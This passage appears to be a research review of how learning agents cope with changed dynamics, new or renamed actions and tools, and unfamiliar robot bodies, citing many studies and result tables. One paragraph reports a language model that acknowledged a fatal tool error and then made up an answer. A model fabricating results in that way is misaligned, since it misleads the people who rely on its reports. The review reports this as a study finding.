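The predictor's error fell by 83% on average. On six of the eight changes, JEPA-TTT came within 0.08 of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes from the new system. The best scores are slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues picked the highest of ten evaluations on the same test episodes. Averaged over all 500 episodes, JEPA-TTT scored 0.571.

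These gains come from practice on the new system, so they are not zero-shot. In a separate comparison with smaller training batches, the best score was 0.729 when the agent kept its updates between episodes and 0.289 when it reset them. One episode was too short for the updates to help much.

### Mistaking physics for appearance

JEPA-TTT has good reason not to update the visual encoder. Suppose a command that used to lift the mug by 10 millimetres now lifts it by 8. An agent that updates its encoder to reduce prediction error could learn to read every height as 25% greater than it is. Its predictions would be right again, since each 8-millimetre lift would register as 10. But the policy would release the mug at 240 millimetres, because the encoder would read that height as 300, the height of the shelf.

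Li and colleagues make a related criticism of PAD, an earlier method that adapts a policy during use. PAD trains the encoder to help predict which action led from one observation to the next. The policy has no separate representation of the hidden physics, so a change in physics can alter how the encoder represents the scene.

There is little direct evidence about how often this causes trouble. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AdaJEPA scored an average of 0.297 with updates to the last part of its encoder and 0.299 without them. That was a mild test, because the updates were small and the agent discarded them after every episode. Freezing the encoder also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues note that JEPA-TTT is not designed for cases where appearance changes at the same time as the dynamics. If rain makes the road both dark and slippery, training the predictor alone could lead it to treat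 a misread image as an effect of the agent's actions.

### When inference fails

**No available action is informative.** *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes data as informative when changing a parameter would noticeably change the likelihood of the observed transitions. By that standard, steady pushing can't separate damping from the effect of a push, and a robot that always takes the dry detour learns nothing about the ledge. This ambiguity becomes a problem only when the remaining explanations imply different actions, as they might when the robot later has to push the object from rest.

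**The test is unsafe.** The 20-test rule at the ledge assumes that slipping on the test patch carries no penalty. If the robot stops testing at its first slip, it slips during testing on 59% of days. Testing therefore stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a slip exceeds about 0.62, and a fall into the pit is 16 worse than the detour. Kumar and colleagues note that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data may be infeasible on rocky ground, because a robot without a good policy would keep falling and could damage itself. They trained the estimator entirely in simulation instead.

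**The true parameter is outside the training range.** Suppose the robot considers only slip rates of 1% and 20%, but the true rate is 8%. It has a 19% chance of getting through 20 test steps without a slip. If it does, it concludes that the floor is almost certainly dry and values the ledge at 7.15, when the true value is 2.90. More accurate information doesn't always help. Outside the training range, Yu and colleagues' policy did better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Similarly, DALI beat agents that received the true gravity and string length. This may be because an estimator tends to give values like those in its training data, which the policy has learned to use.

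**The robot can work out the new dynamics too late.** Half a second of history is enough for a robot that has slipped on oil but is still standing. It is not always enough after a sudden large disturbance. Kumar and colleagues report that unexpected drops on stairs sometimes made their robot fall. On the wet ledge, the robot has a 59% chance of falling within four steps, so it needs evidence of the new dynamics before it takes the first step.

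## Acting with new or altered actions

A robot that has worked out how slippery the floor is still has to choose from the commands it trained with. If an engineer adds a command for moving along a handrail, knowing how slippery the floor is doesn't help the robot use the new command.

### Why a trained network can't use a new command

The last layer of an ordinary policy network has one set of weights, wᵢ, for each command. The earlier layers turn the observation into a list of numbers, h(s), and the policy picks command i with probability

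π(aᵢ | s) = exp(wᵢ · h(s)) / Σ exp(wⱼ · h(s)),

where the sum runs over all commands j. Training gives each set of weights its meaning. An engineer can add a fifth set for the handrail, but until the robot trains with it, the command's score has nothing to do with its effect. Suppose "east" scores 5 at the start of the ledge and every other command, including the new one, scores 0. The robot then picks the handrail only 0.7% of the time, even on a wet floor, where it is the best choice.

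Replacing actions without changing their number causes similar problems. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) tested Algorithm Distillation. This method trains a network on the recorded learning histories of other agents so that it can improve over several episodes without changing its weights. The network's success rate fell when they shuffled the actions or swapped in new ones. Adding shuffled action sets to the training data did not fix this.

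The remedy depends on what happened to the commands:

| Change | What to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Commands swapped or renamed | Translate the old commands | The correct translation |
| Motors stronger or weaker | Rescale the commands | Commands that stay within the allowed range |
| Commands delayed | Predict the state in which the command will take effect | A good model of the dynamics |
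| Command removed | Mask it | A policy that ranks the other commands correctly |
| Command added, with examples of its effect | Give the policy a description of the effect | Training with many described actions |
| Command added, effect unknown | Let the agent try it | Memory and safe opportunities to experiment |

### Delays and removed commands

If a command b has not yet taken effect, an engineer can use a model f to predict the next state, f(s, b), and give the old policy that state instead of the current state s. A robot one step short of a corner would then issue the turn command in time. This correction is less reliable on a wet ledge, where the robot may fall while carrying out b.

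When a command is removed, the usual fix is to mask it by setting its score to minus infinity. Its probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. The agent can then choose badly if training never ranked the remaining commands. With the scores above, masking "east" leaves the robot equally likely to go north, south or west, and south is off the edge. A network that had learned accurate values for all four commands would pick north and take the detour.

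Masks also help during training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking with the common alternative of penalizing invalid actions. Masking still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even the first reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another problem with training without masks. When an agent learns to avoid an invalid action in the states it visits, the shared layers of its network also make that action less likely in states it has not visited, where the action may be valid. For example, a robot that learns not to use "open door" in corridors may become less likely to use it at a door.

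### Describing actions by their effects

An agent could use an action it has never taken if its policy received a description of that action as input. In *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) trained policies that choose a point in a space of action representations, and a second component converts that point into an action. This let an agent guess the outcomes of actions similar to ones it had tried, but the set of actions was fixed.

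*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) extends the idea to actions that the agent meets only after training. In the paper's example, someone making a salad with unfamiliar tools sees a blade's thin edge and infers that it will cut vegetables.

The method starts by recording what each action does outside the task. In CREATE, a physics puzzle, a script fires a test ball at each tool 1,024 times from various angles and at various speeds. An encoder compresses all the recordings for one tool into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. A decoder is trained to reconstruct each recording from the embedding and a separate code for that recording, which forces the embedding to capture what the recordings have in common. Tools of the same type, such as cannons or buckets, get similar embeddings.

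The policy then scores every available action from its embedding, cᵢ, and the current state:

π(aᵢ | s, A) = exp(u(cᵢ, s)) / Σ exp(u(cⱼ, s)).

The same network, u, scores every action, so the policy accepts any number of actions in any order. In the puzzles, a separate output specifies where to place the tool.

A policy can still overfit to the training actions by relying on a few of them. To counter this, Jain and colleagues offered a different random subset of actions in each episode and added a reward for varied choices. They also kept the version of the policy that did best on a separate validation set of actions.

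They tested the method on four kinds of task, with about half the actions for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test:

| Task | Actions | Description of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid through a gap in a wall of lava | 1,024 sequences of five moves | Paths on an empty grid |
| Recommend products that users will click on | 10,000 products | A ready-made list of 16 numbers |
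| Guide a ball to a goal (CREATE, 12 puzzles) | 2,111 tools | Paths of the test ball |
| Stack a tall, stable tower | 810 shapes | Pictures from many angles |

Each baseline changed one part of the design. One encoded every recording separately and averaged the results. Another had the policy output a point in the embedding space and took the nearest available action. The last trained an ordinary policy and replaced each of its choices with the most similar new action. With unseen actions, the full method did better than these baselines on three CREATE puzzles and the other three tasks. The ordinary policy did well in training but poorly in the test, because the new action that is most similar overall may differ in the one respect that matters for the task.

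Removing the random subsets raised training scores but lowered test scores. Training the encoder on the test actions as well gave almost no improvement, so its unfamiliarity with new tools was not the main limit. Performance fell gradually as the tools became less like those in training. With entirely new types of tool, such as fans and conveyor belts for a policy trained with trampolines and cannons, the agent still had reasonable success on three CREATE puzzles. It did poorly with new types of shape in the stacking task.

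On one CREATE puzzle, an agent trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match the method's zero-shot score. An ordinary policy with a new final layer needed over 1 million. The score is zero-shot in the sense that the agent never practised the puzzle with the new tools. The method still needed data describing them, about 7,000 ball positions per tool, which these comparisons leave out.

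### Actions that depend on other actions

The formula used by Jain, Szot and Lim scores each action separately, so the ratio of two actions' probabilities, exp(uᵢ − uⱼ), stays the same whatever other actions are available. This is a problem if one action is useful only in combination with another. *Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a nail, which is worth choosing only if a hammer is also available.

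The AGILE method uses a graph attention network, in which each action's score can depend on the other available actions. It did better than policies that score actions separately, in recommendation and in tasks with changing sets of tools or skills. The project page, *Learning Action Relations for Reinforcement Learning*, shows a grid where the agent can cross lava if it has a digging skill. The AGILE agent makes sure the skill is available before entering the lava, while a policy that ignores the other actions learns a worse route.

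Some action sets keep growing. For example, a shop that adds products every week cannot retrain its recommender from scratch each time. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) models this problem as a lifelong MDP, an ordinary MDP that gains new actions at intervals. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) designs a policy whose number of parameters does not depend on the number of actions. Sinii and colleagues note that this policy still needs some further training when new actions arrive.

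Action sets can also shrink, as when a robot hand loses a finger. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, let the agent explore without rewards whenever its actions change. An encoder, f, turns each observed change of state into a representation, and a decoder, g, identifies the action that caused it. Training minimizes

−log g(a | f(s, s′)).

The policy outputs a representation, which in effect specifies a change, and the decoder picks an action to produce that change. New actions get new decoder outputs, and a mask hides the outputs for actions that are no longer available. A penalty discourages changes to the decoder weights that mattered most for earlier action sets, so the agent can return to those sets. The method did better than other continual-learning methods in three environments. It assumes a finite list of actions whose effects don't depend on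 which other actions are available.

### Finding out what unlabelled actions do

An agent with memory can learn the effects of new actions by trying them. Sinii and colleagues built Headless-AD, a version of Algorithm Distillation without the fixed final layer. It represents each action with a random vector and changes these vectors at each training step. Because the vectors carry no information about the actions, the network has to infer what each action does from the record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. Its input begins with a list of the available actions' vectors, and it outputs a vector that the software matches to one of them.

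In one test, the agent had to find a hidden goal on a grid. Each action was a sequence of three moves, and training used 50 of the 125 possible sequences. Average success was 87% across action sets that included unseen sequences and the full set of 125. In another test, the agent had to find the best of several options with random payoffs. It trained with at most 20 options, yet with 50 it matched Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for this problem. Without the list of names, its advantage over random choice was about half as large. Both tasks are simple. Sinii and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns by trying actions may do harm before it learns which are harmful.

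With this method, the agent also needs time to experiment. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes a robotics project whose team rejected this approach because every action immediately changed which actions were available next. Anything the robot learned about one set of actions would have been out of date before the robot could use it.

Language-model agents now face a harder version of the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of turn-based puzzle games, each with its own selection of controls. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the agent what the controls do or how to complete a level. The scoring penalizes wasteful experiments. According to *Schema* (2026), the credit for a completed level is

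min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that by October 2026, language models with well-designed harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory and tools) had saturated the public games. Agents can therefore work out unlabelled controls efficiently in at least some settings. But developers can study the 25 public games, while the organizers keep 110 others for their own evaluations and competitions. An agent can also restart a game after a mistake, unlike the robot at the pit.

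### Language-model agents with altered tools

A language-model agent calls a tool by writing its name and arguments as text, and its prompt describes every available tool, so it needs no new output to use a new one. After further training with one set of tools, however, it may rely on their names and neglect the descriptions.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested this by renaming the actions in 16 environments without changing the tasks or the actions' effects. The prompt described each renamed action. The table shows scores in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Unlike the GPT models, the AgentLM models had trained on demonstrations that included this shop.

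| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

In one example, a trained agent kept writing "click" even after the shop's reply listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions. But Qwen3-8B, trained on different demonstrations in another version of the shop, still scored over 80 with either set of new names, compared with 86.4 with the original ones. GPT-5-mini's low score with symbols shows that an agent without this training can also fail.

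Gu and colleagues also made both the old and new names available and counted which ones the agents used. In a household game, AgentLM-70B used the old names about ten times as often as the new ones. In WebShop it used both almost equally often, even though renaming had severely lowered its score there. A test that leaves the old names in place can therefore miss this drop.

These agents learned from demonstrations. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, using 2,501 requests that each called for one or more tools. In one test they added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under a new name, and the request asked for the better option. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to notice that the familiar tool was now the wrong choice:

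| Training and tool names | Original tools (%) | Better tool added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original names | 73.3 | 29.3 |
| Standard training, neutral names in the test | 70.7 | 46.0 |
| Training on varied tool lists, neutral names | 74.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, with a consistency penalty | 74.9 | 53.6 |

Neutral names such as "function_01" accounted for most of the improvement. The consistency penalty, which discourages the model from choosing differently between equivalent lists of tools, added about two points. The researchers trained each version only once. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, needed no help with this test, scoring 84.8% with or without the extra tool. Its score fell to 60.2% when the request no longer asked for a cheaper or faster tool, but choosing the familiar tool is not clearly a mistake in that case.

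Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. Both versions coped when the keyword for a tool's arguments changed. When tools had random names, or a familiar tool's description now prohibited its use, the model trained on demonstrations made more errors than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The model trained on demonstrations was also more likely to apply an old rule after the description changed, for example multiplying by 0.5 when the tool now used 0.1.

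Varied demonstrations largely fixed these problems. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the normal tools. For the last row, the researchers altered 30% of the demonstrations by renaming tools or adding unexpected replies and errors.

| Model | Familiar tool now prohibited | Reply redirects to another tool | Required order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
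| Ordinary demonstrations | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 |
| Varied demonstrations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 |

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how 22 kinds of change to a set of 199 requests affected 21 models. Typos and rephrasing lowered scores by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or similar tools usually lowered them by 10 to 20 points, an error after the first call by about 30, and misleading information about tools by about 40.

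These results seem to support the claim that changed observations are the easy case, but that depends on how the changes are labeled. Zhou and colleagues class misleading tool information as a change in reward, but the agent reads it as text in its prompt, so this report would call it a change in observations plus a new tool to choose from. The error test is also debatable, because an agent gets full credit for calling the right tool again after an authorization failure, even though stopping might be better.

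Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with domain randomization, varying the requests and tool lists. The loss from misleading information fell from 45 to 33 points. The loss from errors fell from 32 to 23, even though training included no such errors. The loss from duplicate and similar tools did not improve.

Most of the models in these studies are small, and the commercial ones are older, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the largest current agents would do.

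### Wrong descriptions, variable effects and missing actions

Methods that rely on descriptions fail if the description is wrong. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped the names of WebShop's two actions, so that each suggested the other, their agent scored zero both before and after the new training. Neutral names solve that problem, but they don't correct a false description. An engineer can check the description of a physical robot's new command by trying the command somewhere safe and comparing the result.

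A description can also be accurate in one state and wrong in another. Jain, Szot and Lim recorded their sequences of moves on an empty grid, but in the task the same sequence might end in lava. The policy has to combine the embedding with the current state, and it can do so only if training included similar situations. A recording of "east" on level ground would not show that a slip beside the pit is fatal, so the recordings should include the states where a mistake would do serious harm. Software tools have a similar problem when one works only after another has run. Both models that Lv and colleagues trained did much worse when the required order was reversed, even though the documentation gave the new order.

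The remaining danger is losing an action that the task requires. Suppose the robot has learned to take the detour on wet days, and "north" stops working. A mask makes it choose among the remaining commands, and if it picks the ledge, it does worse on average than by standing still. It needs a command for stopping or asking for help, and training in which using that command is sometimes the right choice.

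Lv and colleagues tested models on tasks where a necessary tool returned a fatal error and had no substitute. The model trained on ordinary demonstrations declined to answer in 0.2% of cases. The one trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the error and then made up an answer, which they attribute to rewards that assume every problem has a solution. The model trained on varied demonstrations, including impossible tasks, declined in 99.6% of cases. Its accuracy on the solvable tests stayed close to normal, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

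## Controlling a body that was not in the training data

Replacing the six-joint arm with the seven-joint one changes the observations, the actions and the dynamics. Engineers have three main ways to transfer a policy to the new arm: give both arms a shared command format, give the policy a description of the new body, or train it on so many bodies that it learns to control one it has not seen. Most recent systems combine these methods.

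A robot described as "unseen" may be absent from the training data entirely, or it may appear there only in other tasks, so that just the pairing of robot and task is new. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, ask researchers to distinguish these cases, because experience on other tasks may already have taught the policy how the robot senses, moves and responds to commands.

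### Commanding the gripper instead of the joints

An end-effector is the device at the tip of a robot arm, usually a gripper. An end-effector command gives the gripper's next position and orientation, or a change in them, and software then finds suitable joint angles by a calculation called inverse kinematics.

A flat arm with one shoulder and one elbow shows how it works. If the two links have lengths L₁ and L₂ and the elbow bends by an angle e from straight, the distance r from shoulder to gripper satisfies

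r² = L₁² + L₂² + 2L₁L₂ cos e.

To reach a mug 60 cm away, an arm with two 40 cm links has to bend its elbow by 83°, and an arm with links of 50 cm and 30 cm has to bend it by 86°. A policy that outputs joint angles would need to learn this difference, but one that outputs gripper positions can issue the same command to both arms. The elbow could also bend the other way, and a seven-joint arm has many more postures to choose from, so the software that converts gripper positions into joint angles needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the posture closest to the current one.

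Some commands have no solution. An arm with links of 30 cm and 25 cm can reach at most 55 cm, so for the mug at 60 cm the formula gives a cosine of 1.38, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

A solution may also require more speed than the motors have. Suppose the gripper of the arm with 40 cm links has to move straight outwards at 10 cm per second. The elbow has to turn at 22° per second when the gripper is 60 cm from the shoulder, and at 91° per second when it is 79 cm away and the arm is almost straight. A slower motor will fall behind, and the gripper will leave its path.

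The calculation also leaves out force. Holding a 900-gram mug 60 cm out from the shoulder takes about 5.3 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, on top of the torque that supports the arm. If the motor is too weak, the gripper sags even though the calculated joint angles were correct. A standing humanoid that reaches for a distant mug also has to shift its weight or take a step, which a gripper command doesn't specify. Ai, Christensen and Su say the gripper's path is not enough for whole-body coordination or for tasks that need a particular dynamic response.

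### How much a shared command format helps

The Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) compares joint commands with gripper commands in the same model. Qwen-RobotManip is a vision-language-action model whose states and actions use a fixed template of 80 numbers. Each of two arms gets 29 of them: seven joint positions, nine numbers for the gripper's position and orientation, one for its opening, and twelve for finger joints. The other 22 are reserved for uses such as a moving base. Training ignores the slots a robot doesn't use.

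Datasets measure gripper movements from different reference points, so the template alone doesn't make two robots' numbers comparable. The team therefore expresses each movement relative to the camera, so that similar-looking movements in the image have similar numbers. This requires a calibrated camera, with a known position and lens.

For the test, the team fine-tuned the model in simulation on demonstrations from one robot, an AgileX with two arms. They then replaced its arms with three other kinds and randomized the scenes. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for this model and for π0.5, an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence.

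| Model and commands | ARX-X5 | UR5 | Franka Panda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, joint angles | 24.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| π0.5, gripper movements | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, joint angles | 37.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, gripper movements | 42.9 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 23.9 |

Gripper commands helped most on the UR5, whose joints are arranged differently from the AgileX's but whose workspace is similar. On the ARX, which resembles the AgileX, they helped one model and hurt the other. The best average is far below the 60.8% that Qwen-RobotManip achieved with gripper commands on the AgileX in randomized scenes. The test was also easier than a real change of arm, because the team kept the cameras in place and started each new gripper in the same pose as the old one.

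These robots, which the report calls unseen, were new only to the fine-tuning. Pretraining had included ARX, UR5 and Franka arms, with about 500 hours of Franka demonstrations from one dataset alone, which makes the 5.9% on the Franka more surprising. Fine-tuning on a single robot may have overwritten some of what the model had learned about the others, as happened to a world model in *XEWorld*.

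### Supplying the geometry as well

An engineer can also leave the robot's body out of the policy's input. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (Magassouba, 2026) argues that a policy shouldn't have to learn geometry that other software can already provide. In the paper's system, existing vision models locate the objects, and a language model breaks the instruction into steps. A network called the Screw Attention Policy then receives the objects' positions and orientations relative to the robot's hand, but no images or joint angles. It outputs a gripper command and a twist, which is six numbers that give the hand's rotational and linear velocity.

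The policy has only about 30,000 learned parameters and was trained on 2,000 demonstrations from one simulated arm. Magassouba then ran it, without further training, on five simulated arms that were new to it, in a benchmark called LIBERO-Cross10. The table compares its success rates with those of π0.5 and the two best earlier methods.

| Method | UR5e | Kinova3 | IIWA | UR10e | xArm7 | Average |
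|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| RoVi-Aug | 15 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9.6 |
| SkelWAM | 13 | 49 | 22 | 62 | 19 | 33.0 |
| Screw Attention Policy | 81 | 87 | 85 | 71 | 77 | 80.2 |

This is strong evidence that the combination works in simulation, but the comparison doesn't show which part matters. The vision software had 3D models of the objects, and the benchmark's own controller turned each twist into joint movements for the arm in use. Engineers had therefore dealt with most of the differences between the bodies before the policy chose a command. Magassouba also took the earlier methods' scores from the SkelWAM paper instead of rerunning those methods.

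A separate experiment gave ordinary networks the same object positions as the Screw Attention Policy. When objects swapped places, the Screw Attention Policy succeeded in 74.7% of attempts and the ordinary networks in fewer than 30%, so its internal representation helps with new layouts. Nobody tested the ordinary networks on the five new arms, where the supplied positions and the shared controller might have been enough without that representation.

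The trials on physical robots used Franka Panda arms, and the policy put a bowl on a plate in 21 of 24 attempts. This is evidence that the policy transfers from simulation to reality, but not that it transfers to a physical arm of another design. A policy that never receives joint angles also cannot detect that an elbow is about to reach its limit.

### Describing the body to the policy

Other systems give the policy a description of the robot. Most robots come with a file in a standard format, URDF, that lists the links and joints, how they connect and how far each joint can turn. These files can describe the same hinge differently, so +30° can bend one arm inwards and an almost identical arm outwards. The Qwen team even found conflicting conventions for the same model of robot in different datasets.

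Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, rewrite each file so that every hinge turns around the same local axis. This changes only the coordinates, so the recorded joint angles remain valid. Their model, HoloBrain-0.5, receives the rewritten description as a graph of joints, along with the position of each camera, so it can relate a joint angle to a place in the image.

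HoloBrain-0.5 was tested on two similar arms, the Piper and the Piper-X. These have the same sensors and the same number of joints, so the arm in use can't be identified from the size of the input. Five of the training tasks were performed only on the Piper, and the test was to perform them on the Piper-X. HoloBrain-0.5 completed 63.3% of the task stages on average, compared with 27.6% for π0 and 17.4% for its successor, π0.5. On one task, moving objects to a basket, HoloBrain-0.5 scored 91.5%, while neither of the others exceeded 2.5%.

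HoloBrain-0.5 had already trained with the Piper-X on other tasks, so the arm was new to it only for these tasks. The π models may not have had that advantage. They also differ from HoloBrain-0.5 in design and training data, and Lin and colleagues did not report this test for a version of their model without the description. A generally better model could explain part of the lead, but probably not all of it, since HoloBrain-0.5 led π0.5 by only about 10 points on 11 tasks for which the models had trained with data from both arms.

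The same model also controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid, which was absent from pretraining. It completed 70.2% of the stages across three tasks, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. Both models had trained on demonstrations from the G1 before the test, so the result was not zero-shot. A separate controller handled whole-body movement.

A design file doesn't record how a particular arm has worn or how its controller is tuned, so two arms with the same file can respond differently to the same command. A policy can infer these differences only from how the arm moves, using the methods for adapting within an episode.

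### Training on a thousand bodies

A policy trained on enough different bodies might learn for itself how a body's description relates to its movement. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai and colleagues tested this on walking. They generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg and the range of their joints. They used 817 of the robots for training and set aside the rest, about a fifth, for testing.

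One network has to control all of these robots, although they have different numbers of joints. It does so by reusing the same small networks for every joint. An encoder combines each joint's sensor readings, z_j, into a summary of the whole body, which the main network turns into a general plan, z. A decoder, μ, then computes the command for joint j as

a_j = μ(g(d_j), z, z_j),

where d_j describes the joint and its motor, and g encodes that description. A robot with 20 joints uses the decoder 20 times, so no output layer has a fixed size.

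First, reinforcement learning produced a separate expert policy for each robot, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors. Then a single network learned to imitate the experts from two billion recorded steps. The researchers repeated the imitation step with between 5% and 100% of the training robots and scored each policy on the robots they had set aside.

Training on more bodies increased the reward. Within one class of robot, using 100% of the bodies instead of 5% increased the total reward, at most doubling it. With all three classes together, the average reward rose from 18 to nearly 30. Policies trained on only one class scored between a fifth and a half as much on the mixed test.

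More bodies also meant more data, so the researchers tested the effect of data alone by keeping just 5% of the bodies, about 40, and recording more steps from each. Once they had four times the smallest amount of data, adding more hardly improved performance. The variety of bodies therefore accounts for most of the gain.

Scores levelled off at around 100 training bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots, but were still rising for humanoids at the largest number tested. The test robots came from the same generator as the training robots, so most of them probably resembled one the policy had trained on. Within a class, the generator did not vary the distribution of mass, the damping of the joints or the type of motor, so a robot with an unusually heavy torso could be much harder to control than the test robots were.

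The best policy also controlled two physical robots it had not trained on, although its training had included robots with a similar structure. The policy received only the robots' description files. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones. The humanoid Unitree H1 walked on a flat laboratory floor, but less well than the Go2. With one rear knee restricted, the Go2 settled into a stable limp. The paper describes this restriction both as a cut to 20% of the knee's range and as a cut by 20%, so it is unclear how severe the test was.

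Walking suits this approach because a simulator can easily generate robots and a reward for each. Folding a shirt requires objects, cameras and usually human demonstrations. Ai, Christensen and Su note that existing robot datasets typically contain only about a hundred bodies.

### Copying a motion or changing the strategy

In a successful transfer, the new robot may move its gripper along the same path as the old one, with different joint angles, or it may have to reach the goal in a different way. Ai, Christensen and Su give the example of a robot that unfolds a garment by shaking it. A robot that can't move fast enough to shake the garment has to open it fold by fold. Inverse kinematics can help the new robot follow the same path, but it can't replace shaking with opening the garment fold by fold.

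*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report on Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5, provides the clearest evidence for a change of strategy. The company had collected laundry-folding data mostly with a pair of light arms and none with its pair of UR5e industrial arms. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

π0.7 folded towels and T-shirts on the UR5e arms without further training. For T-shirts, it completed 85.6% of the task on average and succeeded fully in 80% of attempts. These scores are for a version that also received generated images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

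For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators controlled the same arms remotely. They had never folded shirts on the UR5e and got no practice. Over three attempts each, they completed 90.9% of the task and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. With 30 human attempts, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the true difference between the two success rates could be larger than the measured one. The operators might also have improved quickly with practice.

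Some of π0.7's motions on the UR5e differed from those recorded on the light arms. Operators of the light arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of the arms better. In another task, putting shirts into a paper bag, the operators of the light arms held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. A single UR5e, which reaches higher, lowered the shirts into the bag.

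π0.7 was the best of three generations of the company's models at this bagging task. All three did well at setting a table, for which several kinds of robot had supplied data. When data came only from the UR5e arms and the test used the smaller pair, π0.5 did badly on the two tasks tried, while π0.7 and its immediate predecessor still did well. Newer models coped better as the bodies became less alike, though they also differed in training data and design, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

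The training data did not show the UR5e doing these tasks, but it did show it doing others, from which π0.7 may have learned that gripping from above works well on these arms. It would then have combined a familiar way of gripping with a familiar task, which is useful but easier than working out a strategy for an unknown body. Ai, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which skills are new when the dataset is so large.

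Earlier experience with the UR5e may also explain why π0.7 didn't need gripper commands. The researchers had compared joint and gripper commands in their previous models, found no clear advantage for either, and used joint angles for the transfer tests. A model that has already controlled an arm can learn what the arm's joint angles do, but it would need another source of that information for an arm it has never controlled.

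By contrast, the Screw Attention Policy adapts to objects but not to the arm. In one test it lifted a bowl over the rim of a basket, a combination that was not in its training. But the policy has no input that shows whether an arm is too short for that movement. *Cloak* has a similar limit, because it uses every new hand as a two-jaw gripper.

### Engineered or learned correspondences

Researchers disagree about how much people should design the match between different bodies. The Qwen team argues that a designed match has to come first, because without it the same physical movement corresponds to different numbers on different robots, and adding data causes interference instead of improvement.

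Their test on a physical ARX robot supports this. They fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on about 6,000 demonstrations from an AgileX-type robot and 130 from the ARX, then gave the ARX four tasks for which it had no demonstrations. It succeeded in 55% of 40 attempts. Success fell to 7.5% without the shared template and to 12.5% without the shared format for gripper movements. The ARX was in the training data, so only its combination with these tasks was new. But all three versions had the same data, so the difference came from the template and the movement format.

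Ai, Christensen and Su accept that designed matches bring immediate gains, but they object that each one contains an assumption about the task that no amount of data can remove. A gripper command assumes that the gripper's path is enough. A method that copies the points of contact assumes that the new hand can touch the object in the same places. They expect representations learned from many bodies to generalize further in the long run, just as learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision and chess.

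The analogy is reasonable, but there is still little direct evidence for it. The essay relies partly on the walking study, which the essay's three authors also helped to write. That study supports training on many bodies, but its policy also received a description of every joint, so it did not learn the correspondence from experience alone. π0.7 shows that a learned policy can change its strategy on a robot it has already used. The essay doesn't report a policy developing a new strategy for manipulating objects with a completely new body.

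The two approaches can work together. In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the gripper's future path across the image as well as the next action. People chose this extra target, but the model has to learn how it relates to each robot's movements. The researchers pretrained the models on three simulated arms and then added 50 demonstrations per task from each target robot, so the results are not zero-shot.

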